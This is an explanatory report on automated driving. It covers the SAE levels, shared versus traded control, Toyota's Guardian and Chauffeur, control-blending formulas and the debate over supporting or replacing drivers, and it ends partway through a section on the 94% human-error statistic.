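# Human agency in automated driving: whether a car should support its driver or replace them

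## How driving can be divided between a person and a car

Driving automation is the use of sensors, computers and motors to do part or all of the driving of a road vehicle. Mechanical cruise control, which holds a set speed, dates from 1958, and carmakers first mass-produced automatic emergency braking in 2006, according to a chronology in *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026), a round table in the Chinese legal newspaper Legal Daily on who pays for the risks of smarter cars. Many new cars now steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches while the driver watches. In a few cities, taxis run with nobody at the wheel.

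As these systems have spread, people have come to disagree about human agency, a person's capacity to act and to have events follow from their choices. Some want automation to support drivers by warning, guiding and correcting them while they drive. Others want it to replace drivers, because a machine can avoid crashes that people cause. Much of what carmakers sell fits neither description well, since the car does most of the driving and a person supervises. Another view is that human control over a car matters but need not lie with the person in the driver's seat. Choosing between these positions requires evidence about crashes, attention and trust. It also requires a clear idea of what a person hands over when a machine does some of the driving, which everyday language describes poorly.

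### Automation and two kinds of autonomy

Automation means that a machine carries out a function that a person used to carry out. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) adopts this definition for cars from the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Dishwashers and cruise control both qualify, and the definition doesn't require the machine to have any freedom in how it does the job.

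Machine autonomy is the extent to which a machine chooses its own course of action without step-by-step instruction. The driverless shuttles that run between airport terminals are highly automated but have almost no autonomy in this sense, because they follow a fixed, enclosed track. A car that has to find its own way around a double-parked van has more autonomy.

Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to govern their own life, which includes going where they have reason to go. Automation can increase it, as when a blind person can summon a driverless taxi at night, or reduce it, as when someone who loves driving can no longer do it. A commuter who finds driving boring may not notice a difference.

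The phrase "autonomous car" blurs these distinctions. The engineering association SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" for that reason in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Roboticists had long used it for systems with the "ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently". People then broadened it to mean little more than "automated", which obscured whether a car depends on outside help such as data from elsewhere. Some speakers use the word only for cars that can drive anywhere, others use it for any automation, and some American state laws use a definition in between. SAE International also objects that autonomy in jurisprudence means self-governance, whereas even the most advanced system runs on algorithms and obeys its users.

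Developers have since begun to build language models into driving systems, which lets the systems interpret what people want more flexibly. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, describes vehicles that reason about goals, remember earlier trips and discuss a manoeuvre with the people inside. Feng points out that flexible reasoning does not settle who performs the driving task or who must step in when the automation cannot go on. A car with advanced reasoning may still need a driver, even though a simple one can do without a driver on an enclosed track.

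### The trip, the manoeuvre and the moment

SAE International divides the effort of driving into three layers, following a scheme that the psychologist John Michon published in 1985. All three are involved when a driver comes up behind a slow lorry on a country road with one lane in each direction.

Strategic effort goes into deciding whether to travel, when, where to and by which route. The driver makes these choices before leaving home, but they still affect decisions on the road. Someone late for a hospital appointment will judge a gap in the oncoming traffic differently from someone out for a Sunday drive. Tactical effort goes into manoeuvres, as the driver checks the mirrors, picks a speed and decides whether and when to overtake. Operational effort consists of the split-second corrections to steering, accelerator and brake that a practised driver makes without thinking.

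The tactical and operational layers together form the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving. SAE International lists six parts of it. Behind the lorry, the driver steers, adjusts speed, and watches the road, judging the lorry's pace and spotting an oncoming motorcycle. They respond to what they see, plan the pass, and make themselves visible with an indicator or a flash of the headlights.

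Strategic choices fall outside the dynamic driving task even when navigation software picks the route, because they remain the user's to make. Driverless taxi fleets complicate this slightly, because the company that dispatches the cars may automate timing, routes and even destinations for its own purposes. In Feng's terms, a passenger in a driverless service still supplies goals and preferences and can question or negotiate with the car, but is never on call to drive. Much of the argument over replacing drivers is about whether a person who keeps the strategic layer and gives up the two below it has lost anything that matters.

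### The SAE levels

The best-known classification of driving automation is the SAE scale, which runs from 0 to 5. The levels differ mainly in who performs the dynamic driving task while the system is on, and who is the fallback, meaning who responds when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain, which includes road types, speeds, weather, light and geographical area.

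| Level | Who performs the dynamic driving task | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person |
| 1 | The person, while the system handles either steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | The system steers and sets the speed; the person watches the road and responds to what the system misses | The person |
| 3 | The system, within its operational design domain | The person, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
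| 4 | The system, within its operational design domain | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could reasonably drive | The system |

The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) gives the levels plainer labels. Level 2, formerly "partial driving automation", is now "driver support for steering AND speed", with continual supervision by the driver.

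A Level 2 system recognises only some of the events on a road, so the driver has to watch for the rest. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must stay ready for a takeover, the moment when a person resumes control from the automation. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop without any response from the person, for instance on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on, so a passenger may sleep. SAE International also expects a Level 3 system to return control whenever the person asks for it, but allows a Level 4 system to delay, such as in the middle of a tight bend.

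SAE International treats the level numbers as names and does not use them to rank systems by merit, sophistication or order of arrival. Airport shuttles, for example, have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, but they run on a track, which makes the job easy. A Level 3 system on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather has a much harder job.

The levels describe intended roles, not actual behaviour, because the manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the feature to do. A person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still its fallback, and a driver who ignores the road under adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is still the driver. A car's level can also change during a trip, for example from Level 0 in a village to Level 2 on the motorway ten minutes later. A simulator study, *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment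 Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), proposes a "dynamic operational level of automation" to follow these changes, as more relevant to daily safety than a static level. SAE International already ties the level to whichever feature is on, so the proposal departs more from how people usually talk about levels than from the standard.

The scale has a larger gap for a dispute about agency. It leaves out automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping aids that act only briefly, and all warnings, because none of them performs the driving task on a sustained basis. Even a car with all of these devices is at Level 0 whenever the driver does the rest. If the car steers and brakes by itself for an hour, it is at Level 2, and SAE International counts its system among those that "support—but do not replace" the driver. That describes the division of tasks accurately, since the person still does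 part of the work. It doesn't show whether the person is better off, and someone who has spent an hour watching a machine steer may well feel displaced.

In this report, driver support means automation that warns, guides or corrects a person who is still driving. Supervised automation means Level 2, where the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch and stay ready to intervene. Driverless operation means Level 4 with no person supervising from the driver's seat.

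### Sharing control and trading control

A level number also does not show whether the person and the machine act at the same time or in turn. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew that distinction in 1978, in work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. They called control shared when "both computer and human are working on the same task at the same time" (quoted by de Winter and colleagues), and traded when the two work on it at different times.

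SAE International discourages the word "control" because lawyers and engineers mean different things by it, and because saying that a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that no human authority remains. In research on sharing and trading control, the word refers fairly concretely to acting on the car's steering and speed.

In haptic shared control, the driver and the machine both exert force on the same wheel or pedal, and each can sense the other's force. For example, when the driver behind the lorry starts to pull out, the steering wheel might push back against their hands. Adaptive cruise control is a form of traded control, because the driver hands over the speed and takes it back later. De Winter and colleagues also class emergency braking as traded control, although the system takes over without the driver handing it control. A driver can use both forms on one journey,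 sharing the steering through a haptic wheel and trading the speed with adaptive cruise control.

A warning does not count as sharing, because the person who hears it still has to decide and act alone. Abbink and co-workers proposed a stricter test in 2018, which requires that the person and the automation each be able to do the shared task alone in the right conditions. The computers that stabilise some military aircraft fail this test because no pilot could do their part. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists use "shared control" for any arrangement in which imperfect automation needs a person. Many such arrangements are really traded control, in which the machine acts and the human monitors. Supervised automation is a form of traded control, even if it is marketed as a partnership.

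Sheridan's group also named four things that a computer can do for its operator. When the two share control, the computer can relieve the person by making the work easier, or extend them so that they perform better than they would alone. When they trade control, it can back the person up in case they fail, as emergency braking does, or replace them, as a driverless taxi does. Trading control is therefore compatible with either side of the debate over whether a car should support its driver or replace them.

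### Four stages of a task

Both distinctions treat a task such as steering as a single unit. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In their model, designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

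On the country road, gathering information means detecting the lorry and the motorcycle. Analysis uses their positions and speeds to estimate that the gap will close in nine seconds, while overtaking would take eleven. The decision is not to overtake, and the action is to ease off the accelerator and stay in the lane. Two cars could both automate much of this sequence and still leave the driver with nearly opposite jobs. One could heavily automate the first half, with radar that detects objects further away than the driver can see and a display that shows the nine seconds, and leave the decision and the action to the driver. The other could take over the steering and the speed but leave the driver to spot the motorcycle.

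Sheridan and Verplank had already divided the decision stage into ten levels of automation. Near the bottom, the computer offers a list of options. At successively higher levels, it suggests one option, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person objects in time. At the top, it acts without consulting anyone. In the lorry example, a car in the middle of this range might suggest overtaking and wait for the driver to tap the indicator, or it might announce that it will overtake and give the driver a few seconds to cancel. Both cars could overtake in the same way, but if the driver does nothing, the first stays behind the lorry while the second moves into the oncoming lane.

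Parasuraman and colleagues offered the scheme as a basis for choosing what to automate. They argued that the choice needs care because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A driver who no longer steers, for example, has the new job of keeping track of what the car is doing.

### The lorry in five cars

The table compares five arrangements. Its last column is only a rough guide, because the law on who must pay or face punishment differs between countries and is changing.

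| Car | Who notices the lorry and the oncoming traffic | Who decides whether to overtake | Who steers | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The driver | The driver | The driver | The driver |
| With emergency braking | The driver; the system also checks for an imminent collision | The driver; the system decides only on an emergency stop | The driver; the system may briefly brake | The driver, as a rule |
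| With haptic shared control | Both | The driver, who feels the system's preference through the wheel | Both at once | The driver, as a rule |
| Supervised (Level 2) | The system in part; the driver must catch what it misses | The driver, or the system under the driver's eye | The system, until the driver intervenes | The driver, and the maker too if a defect contributed |
| Driverless (Level 4) | The system | The system | The system | Nobody in the car; in a taxi fleet, the company behind the service is the first to face questions |

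In a car with emergency braking, the driver alone decides whether to overtake. If the driver looks down and gets too close to the lorry ahead, the system brakes hard and returns control a moment later. A haptic system is involved throughout, but a driver who is sure the gap is large enough can push through its resistance.

In a supervised car, the system steers and does much of the noticing, but the driver is still responsible for the result. In a Chinese guiding case recounted by Legal Daily, a drunk person switched on a Level 2 system, defeated its monitoring with an illegal accessory, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The court held that this person was still the driver and convicted them of dangerous driving.

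In a Level 3 car, the division of driving between person and car changes during the trip. The person may be watching a film while the car follows a lorry, then have to take over within seconds when roadworks appear. Feng imagines the car asking its user to look up, and the user glancing at the road and replying, "I'm ready." The user may understand the road ahead or may have glanced at it only because the car asked, and the car has to act on the glance either way.

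### What is on the road in late 2026

Supervised automation is now common in China, the largest car market. Legal Daily reports that an industry ministry official said in July that 70.5% of new cars sold there in 2026 had Level 2 systems, and 34.2% had a version that follows a navigation route through city streets. Everything sold to Chinese consumers as "autonomous driving" is still at Level 2 or below, as the traffic police have repeatedly reminded buyers.

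Level 3 systems are still uncommon. By 2022 Mercedes-Benz had a certified Level 3 system, Drive Pilot. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for trials in designated parts of Beijing and Chongqing. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, describes Level 3 cars as "very rare" in the United States.

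Carmakers seem in no hurry to change that. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) reports that the industry is turning away from racing to reach higher levels and towards "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3 performance. The SAE scale has no such level, because SAE International rules out fractional and intermediate levels. The person either has to supervise or doesn't, and in a "Level 2+" car they do, even if the drive feels as though they don't need to. Mercedes-Benz itself is opening a point-to-point driver-assistance system to early users in selected California cities in December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

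Driverless operation at Level 4 exists mainly as a taxi service, and no Level 5 cars exist. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started limited service in Austin in 2024. Its cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in those four cities between 2021 and 2024, by the IIHS count, while human drivers there covered about 222 billion.

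## The case for a car that supports its driver

People who favour driver support generally agree that machines could prevent many of the crashes that people cause, but they deny that this requires replacing the driver. A car can use its sensors to protect someone who is still driving and still has authority over the car.

### Guardian and Chauffeur

Gill Pratt, who heads the carmaker Toyota's research institute for automated driving, has made this argument more publicly than anyone. Since it opened, the institute has developed both Chauffeur, which drives the car by itself at Level 4 or 5, and Guardian, which leaves the driving to a person and acts when it predicts a crash. The transcript of his speech at a Las Vegas trade fair, Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), gives Guardian's purpose as "amplifying, rather than replacing human ability".

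Both systems use the same technology. Pratt explained to IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that sensors and maps locate the car, a prediction system estimates how nearby traffic will move, and a planner works out a path. Chauffeur uses that path to control the steering and brakes, while Guardian uses it to judge whether the driver is heading for trouble. If so, Guardian can warn the driver, nudge them or, in the worst cases, briefly take over.

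Developers usually justify Level 4 cars by the lives they would save, which Pratt called "backwards thinking, even if you assume it'll be 10 times safer". He argues that if sensing, prediction and planning are what make a driverless car safe, they can also protect a car with a human driver, so saving lives is not in itself a reason to remove the driver. Pratt accepts that there may be other reasons. A taxi or haulage firm without drivers has lower costs, and Toyota acknowledged in December 2019 that Chauffeur could give mobility to people who cannot drive because of age or infirmity.

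A machine can also be useful as a backup long before it is good enough to drive alone. In MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration*, an account of an online talk, Avinash Balachandran of the Toyota institute says that reaching "a 90 percent capability" is relatively easy but getting from there to 100 is very hard. Suppose a driver mishandles one dangerous situation in 1,000 and a machine mishandles one in ten. The machine would fail a hundred times as often as the driver if it replaced them, but as a backup that caught nine in ten of the driver's mistakes, it would reduce failures to one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on generous assumptions. The machine must be no more likely to fail when the driver does, though fog might impair both. It must also never make a safe situation dangerous or make the driver careless.

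Pratt also doubted that the public would accept driverless cars as soon as they became safer than people. In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), he asked whether Americans would tolerate machines that were twice as safe as human drivers but still killed 17,500 people a year. Two years later he concluded that the industry had "a moral obligation" to use the technology in the meantime, and that Guardian was the way to do it. That interim period has since ended in the few cities where Waymo's taxis run without drivers, but it may last a long time elsewhere. John Leonard, an MIT professor who helps steer the institute's research, said in the same talk as Balachandran that today's teenagers will need driving licences for much longer than many forecasts suggest.

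Pratt also claims that Guardian is better at keeping drivers attentive. The better an automated system performs, the more people tend to overtrust it, which is why the Cadillac Super Cruise, a Level 2 system, has cameras that watch the driver's eyes. "In Guardian, we've flipped the whole nature of who guards whom," Pratt told IEEE Spectrum. In Mobility Engineering's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*, Ryan Eustice, a senior vice president at the institute, reasons that driving provides enough stimulation to keep people engaged, while supervising a machine may not. He adds that Guardian doesn't fit the SAE levels, since it isn't meant to relieve the driver of the task. A car with Guardian would be at Level 0 while its owner drives, like one with emergency braking, even if it had all the sensors and software of a driverless taxi.

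This reasoning assumes that drivers won't learn to rely on Guardian. Experience with automatic emergency braking offers some support for that assumption. David Abbink, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, observes in the debate by de Winter and colleagues that nobody holds down the accelerator and trusts emergency braking to keep them safe. But emergency braking acts only when a collision is perhaps 0.8 seconds away, and few people would want to rely on that. If Guardian helps earlier and more smoothly, drivers have more reason to relax.

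Cost is another difficulty. Toyota said in its 2019 statement that it needed breakthroughs in performance relative to hardware cost before it could fit such systems to many vehicles. A taxi company can spread the cost of expensive sensors over thousands of paid trips, but a private buyer has to pay for them on a car that is parked most of the day. The hardware would have to become cheap for Guardian to reach far more people than Chauffeur.

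### The driver as a rider

Abbink also wants to keep people driving, but his argument is about responsibility. He holds that as long as drivers have to answer for what happens when the automation fails, they should share control with it instead of taking turns with it. Once carmakers trust a system enough to accept responsibility themselves, he would let it drive alone. His position therefore applies to most cars on sale today but not to a driverless taxi.

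A person who has to answer for a failure needs to notice it in time. A driver who supervises automation depends on intermittent information from warnings, displays and the system switching off. A driver whose hands are on a guided steering wheel feels the machine's steering continuously, including when it weakens or pulls the wrong way. The system can also learn from the driver's corrections which path they prefer. The drawback is that the driver cannot let go and do something else, though Abbink argues that drivers who supervise automation shouldn't do that either.

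His laboratory built an accelerator pedal on this principle. It uses the same automation as adaptive cruise control, but turns the output into force against the driver's foot. If the car gets too close to the lorry ahead, the pedal pushes back, and the driver decides whether to ease off. Later sections compare how well such designs perform with how well automation that takes turns with the driver does.

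Abbink compares the relationship between driver and car to horse riding, an image he takes from *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (2003), a NASA paper on aircraft and cars by Flemisch, Adams and colleagues. They ask the reader to imagine a cyclist who has to keep stopping in a crowded park to read a map. A mounted policeman can look elsewhere as he rides through the same crowd, because the horse avoids trees and people without instruction. He still feels what the horse is doing through the reins and saddle. He can loosen the reins to let the horse choose its own path, or tighten them to direct it closely. Flemisch and colleagues suggest that these may be two ends of a continuous scale.

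They wanted to fix a problem in airliners, where pilots supervised automation through displays and sometimes had to ask what it was doing. In a vehicle built on the horse metaphor, people would feel what the automation was going to do through an active joystick or steering wheel, and could take closer control by gripping it more firmly. The vehicle should follow its user's wishes "unless there is good cause for deviation". If it deviates, the user should be able to sense how serious the situation is and what the vehicle is about to do.

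Flemisch and colleagues caution that riding takes substantial training, that horses require vigilance even on routine outings, and that engineers should not expect to build anything as capable as a horse soon. De Winter, who argues against Abbink in their debate, adds that horse riding may cause more injuries and deaths than any other recreation. He also complains that the metaphor gives no guidance on how to build such a car. That criticism is a little harsh, because the 2003 paper proposes a force-feedback stick as a starting point, although it leaves open how control would pass between the loose and the tight rein.

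Later work produced prototypes. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* compares a haptic system based on the horse metaphor with one called Conduct-by-Wire, in which the driver delegates whole manoeuvres through a special interface. A Conduct-by-Wire driver behind the lorry would order the car to overtake. With the haptic system, the driver would begin to steer out and feel whether the car supported the manoeuvre.

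### High automation with high human control

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, like the SAE levels, runs in one direction, so it's natural to read each step towards automation as a step away from human control. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks this reading has misled designers. His *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts automation and human control on separate axes of a chart, so a product can be high on both.

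One of Shneiderman's examples is a phone camera. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaky hands, but the user composes the picture and can tap the screen to move the focus from a bush to the person behind it. On his chart, the cars of 1980 have modest automation and high human control, while the self-driving cars of 2020 have high automation and too little human control. His goal for 2040 is a car that is high on both.

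The chart also marks a danger at the far end of each axis. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, whose designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Excessive human control also kills people, and Shneiderman approves of some limits on drivers' freedom, such as devices that test a driver's breath and stop a drunk person from starting the engine.

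The framework shows that more automation needn't mean less human control, but it doesn't show that a particular car achieves both. Shneiderman says objective measures of control still need to be developed, and without them a manufacturer can describe almost any car as high in human control. His examples also complicate the case for Guardian. He places airbags and anti-lock brakes among systems with high automation and low human control, because they have to act before a person could. When Guardian swerves around an obstacle, it belongs in the same group, even if the driver has had full control for the rest of the trip.

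Shneiderman also disagrees with Pratt's description of Guardian and the driver as "teammates". He insists that computers are tools and should support what people do. This matters when the driver and the machine would act differently, since a tool should give way to its user but a teammate might refuse.

### What happens when driver and machine disagree

When the driver and the car disagree, the outcome depends on how engineers combine their commands. The three main methods leave the driver with very different amounts of power.

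Haptic guidance works through force. The machine calculates the steering-wheel angle it would choose, θ_ref, and compares it with the wheel's actual angle, θ. A motor then applies a torque, or twisting force, of

τ = K(θ_ref − θ)

where K is the stiffness of the guidance. Suppose that K is 2 newton metres per radian. Behind the lorry, the driver turns the wheel 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) to the left to pull out, while the system would keep it straight. The motor pushes back to the right with 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 newton metres. At the rim of an ordinary steering wheel, that is about the weight of 200 grams.

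The push on the steering wheel grows with the difference between the driver's angle and the machine's, so the driver feels which way the machine would steer and how large the difference is. They can resist by holding the wheel still and override the system by pushing harder, without switching anything off. The steering wheel keeps its mechanical link to the front wheels, so the car goes where the driver steers. This depends on a modest K. If engineers raise it to 40, the same difference in angle produces 8 newton metres, or more than four kilograms of force at the rim, and a weak or startled driver might not be able to override it. De Winter cites research on emergency steering that found stiff guidance suppresses harmful steering by drivers but may be too strong to override when the automation is at fault.

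Blending combines the two commands electronically before they reach the road wheels, according to

u = (1 − α)u_driver + αu_machine

where u is the command that the car carries out and α is the machine's share, between 0 and 1. If α is 0.25, the driver asks for 10 degrees and the machine for 2, the car steers 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 degrees. For this to work, the steering wheel cannot be rigidly connected to the road wheels. The driver may therefore feel nothing in their hands and notice only that the car has turned less than they expected. They can compensate by steering further, and would need about 12.7 degrees to get the 10 they wanted. As α approaches 1, their steering stops having any effect.

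Averaging can also produce a command that neither party would have chosen. If a box falls off the lorry, the driver might steer 10 degrees to the left while the machine steers 10 degrees to the right. With α at 0.5, the two commands cancel out and the car drives straight into the box. Engineers who use blending therefore have to check that the combined command is safe, not just the two original commands.

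Envelope protection starts from the driver's command and changes it as little as possible. From all the commands that the software considers safe, the system selects the one nearest to what the driver asked for:

choose u to minimise |u − u_driver|, subject to u being safe

If the driver's own command is safe, it is also the nearest safe command, so the car simply carries it out.

A bend in the road shows how the limit works. A car that takes a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. The tyres can supply at most μg, where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The highest speed at which the car can hold the bend is therefore

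v_max = √(μgr)

On a curve with a radius of 50 metres and friction of 0.7, the limit is √(0.7 × 9.81 × 50), or about 18.5 metres per second (67 km/h). A driver who asks for 60 km/h gets it, but one who asks for 80 gets only about 67. The driver feels nothing unusual until the car reaches the limit, when the accelerator stops adding speed or the brakes come on. In a strict version, pressing harder makes no difference. Designers can let a firm push override the limit, but then they can no longer guarantee that the car stays within it.

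Pratt's model for Guardian is the modern fighter jet, in which a computer translates the pilot's stick movements into commands that keep the aircraft stable and inside its safe limits. The institute calls its combination of the second and third methods "blended envelope control". According to Pratt, the driver feels "100 percent in control" most of the time, and the system begins to nudge the car back when the car nears the edge of the envelope. In the blending formula, α would be zero well inside the envelope and would rise as the car approached the edge.

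### What carmakers have built and sold

Pratt told IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that Guardian features would "trickle into production vehicles soon". In 2019 he promised that Toyota would build Guardian and offer it to other carmakers. Toyota also planned to make Guardian standard on the e-Palette, a vehicle for transport services, as a second check on whichever driverless system the operator chose.

Toyota does not appear to have sold a car with Guardian under that name by late 2026. RoboticsTomorrow's *Toyota Research Institute Showcases Latest AI-Assisted Driving Technology* (2023) describes a demonstration for journalists at a California racetrack, with research vehicles and simulators. MIT's account of Leonard and Balachandran's talk also says that Toyota Research Institute is still refining Guardian. Toyota did make automatic emergency braking, a much simpler form of envelope protection, standard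 on nearly all its American models some years earlier.

The evidence for Guardian itself comes mainly from demonstrations. In 2018 a Toyota test car, with a person driving and its automation off, recorded a three-car crash on a California motorway in which nobody was injured. Engineers turned the data into a simulation and then restaged the crash on a test track with a soft dummy vehicle. Guardian's best option was to accelerate out of the way. Pratt took this as evidence that Guardian could have prevented the crash or made it less serious. But the engineers had used that crash to develop the system, so the test shows little about how it would handle a new one.

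Car buyers can already get haptic guidance as lane-keeping assistance, which applies a light torque when the car strays from its path. The versions on sale are cruder than those in Abbink's laboratory. De Winter points out that Volvo's Pilot Assist needs status lights to show whether it is on and warnings to make drivers keep their hands on the wheel.

BMW has gone further with the electric iX3. BMW Group's *Symbiotic Drive* describes assistance that stays on when the driver steers or brakes, infers the driver's intention from their steering and gaze, and resumes afterwards. The name resembles "symbiotic driving", a term Abbink's group coined for two-way learning between driver and car. BMW Group calls the iX3 the world's first model in which drivers can adjust both steering and braking this way. A version that follows a route through city streets is due to launch in Germany at the end of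 2026.

The iX3 meets part of Abbink's demand, because a driver can correct the car without switching from automatic to manual control. But it is still supervised automation, and Abbink wants the person to drive while the car guides. On motorways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel, and then they cannot feel any guiding force through it. BMW also tells customers that they remain responsible, and Abbink wants drivers who remain responsible to share control throughout.

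Most of the plans for which Toyota has given dates are not for driver support. According to *Toyota veut des voitures capables de presque conduire toutes seules dès 2028* (Loupia, 2026), the company intends to sell private cars with "Level 2++" supervised driving from 2028 and to have Level 4 commercial vehicles by 2030. *Toyota and Waymo advance autonomous driving collaboration* (Leggett, 2026) reports that the two companies will begin to expand a fleet of self-driving Toyota bZ4X cars in Japan in 2027. These plans don't contradict Pratt, who always presented Chauffeur as half of the programme, but Chauffeur now has partners and launch dates.

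### Correcting a driver and deciding for them

The institute told Inside Unmanned Systems that with Guardian the human is "always in control" and the technology "intervenes to prevent crashes". Both cannot be true at the same moment, because a system that corrects what a driver does is deciding what the car will do. Pratt said in his speech that drivers with Guardian feel in full control on a slalom course lined with cones, yet they never hit a cone "no matter what input" they give. Those drivers are not in full control, because their input cannot change the outcome.

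Defenders can reply that the driver still chooses the destination, route, lane and speed, and that the system blocks only the few commands that would end in a crash. Almost nobody wants to hit the cone or slide off the bend, so the correction serves the driver's own purpose, whereas Chauffeur takes over every manoeuvre, including those a person could have performed safely in several ways. The reply is convincing when physics sets the limit of safe driving and the system can identify it accurately.

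The system often has to estimate the limit. Rain might reduce the friction on the 50-metre bend from 0.7 to 0.4, which lowers the highest safe speed from 67 km/h to about 50. If the software still uses the dry-road value, it allows a speed at which the car will slide. If it uses the wet-road value on a dry road, it holds the driver to 50 km/h even though the driver can see that the road is dry.

Other road users make the edge harder still to locate. The Toyota Research Institute concedes that envelope control is much more difficult in a car than in a fighter jet, because a car's envelope also depends on how well the system perceives and predicts everything around it. In the lorry example, if the gap in the oncoming traffic will last nine seconds and overtaking takes eleven, nearly everyone would want the car to refuse. If the gap will last twelve seconds, the car will allow the driver to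 overtake if its engineers required a margin of half a second, but not if they required two seconds. A driver on the way to hospital might accept the smaller margin. By enforcing the larger one, the system makes an ordinary driving decision about how much risk to take, and dense traffic involves many such decisions.

Some of Guardian's interventions also do much more than slightly adjust the driver's commands. In one demonstration, a car pulls out from behind a row of parked cars, and Guardian steers into the next lane and back. In the restaged motorway crash, it accelerated, which Pratt suggested might also have helped other vehicles avoid a collision. He called this an "Altruistic Guardian", although a driver might not have agreed to act for the benefit of strangers. If the driver falls asleep, Guardian drives the car and, in Leonard's words, "will offer at some point to give it back".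 Until then, it performs the same function as Chauffeur, and the software determines when the person is fit to drive again.

The horse metaphor has the same difficulty. Flemisch and colleagues note that a horse may stop following a rider who seems inexperienced or uncertain, particularly when the risk is high. A car that did the same would give the least weight to drivers who most need help, when the decision matters most.

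How much this troubles a driver may depend on whether they notice it. Pratt presents the "seamless blend" of human and machine as an advantage, but drivers cannot contest or learn from a correction they cannot feel. Haptic guidance lets drivers feel when the car's input conflicts with their own, but a determined driver can push through it and crash.

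## The case for a car that replaces its driver

People who want to replace drivers argue that a car defeats the purpose of automation if a determined driver can override its guidance and crash. If a person has final control, they say, the car will carry out that person's mistakes however good its sensors are. They add that driver support does not help people who cannot drive at all.

### Sheridan's oxymoron

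Thomas Sheridan, who had helped to define shared and traded control, later asked whether the fashionable phrase "human-centred automation" was a contradiction. Sheridan (1995) observed in *Human centered automation* that designers keep a person in the system to monitor it and step in when it fails, and that people may not do this well. In a passage that de Winter and colleagues quote, he asks whether a system is less automatic to exactly the extent that it is human-centred. His examples included high-speed trains and nuclear power plants, whose designers keep operators' hands off the controls in critical situations because people can be slow and unreliable.

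Writing about aviation in *Automation as alien*, Sheridan (2014) reads much of the research as favouring a level between full automation and full human control. He suggests that automation should perhaps take over tasks that someone must complete within a fixed time, though he wonders whether designers can define such moments clearly enough. Driving involves many short deadlines, such as the few seconds a driver has to abandon an overtaking manoeuvre.

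De Winter applies Sheridan's question to cars in the debate with Abbink. About 1.35 million people die on the world's roads each year, and he attributes most of these deaths to drivers who fail to notice something, lose control, speed or run red lights. He argues that small risks add up over a lifetime, and that an American has about a 1 in 101 chance of dying in a car crash. This is his reply to researchers who call driving remarkably safe because there are few deaths per kilometre. He calls it a moral imperative to hand control to automation where feasible, and is surprised that the law still allows manual driving.

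He also expects machines to keep improving, because companies and investigators study failures and engineers then correct the design. A correction can reach every car in a fleet, whereas each new human driver has to learn from the beginning.

The claim that a person in the loop preserves human error depends on how good the machine already is. Suppose that a machine mishandles one dangerous situation in 100,000, and that a driver with the power to override it would catch half of those failures. The driver would then prevent one failure in every 200,000 situations. But if the same driver panicked and wrongly overrode the machine once in 10,000 situations, they would cause 20 failures for each one they prevented. In general, the power to override makes the car safer only if

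pc > (1 − p)w

where p is the machine's failure rate, c is the share of its failures that the driver catches, and w is how often the driver wrongly overrides it when it is right. The numbers are invented, but they show why the two sides can disagree without either reasoning badly. If the machine failed one time in ten, this driver would be well worth having. De Winter makes a related calculation from a simulator study of emergency steering, which a later section examines.

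De Winter argues that people and machines should take turns driving, but his reasoning leads towards removing the driver as machines improve. Petermeijer, the third participant in the debate, notes that both opponents see a fully autonomous car as a desirable goal. They disagree about what to do until engineers can build one that works everywhere.

### What the 94% figure measures

Advocates of driverless cars often cite the statistic that human error causes 94% of road accidents. It appears in *Waymo*, an account by X, the research division of Google's parent company. The number comes from a survey by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has warned against reading it as the share of accidents that human error causes.

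Between 2005 and 2007, researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, a sample representing about 2.2 million across the United States. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events leading up to it. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2018), they assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, with the rest unknown. NHTSA insists that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. According to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2013), several NHTSA officials said they deliberately avoid talking about causation here.

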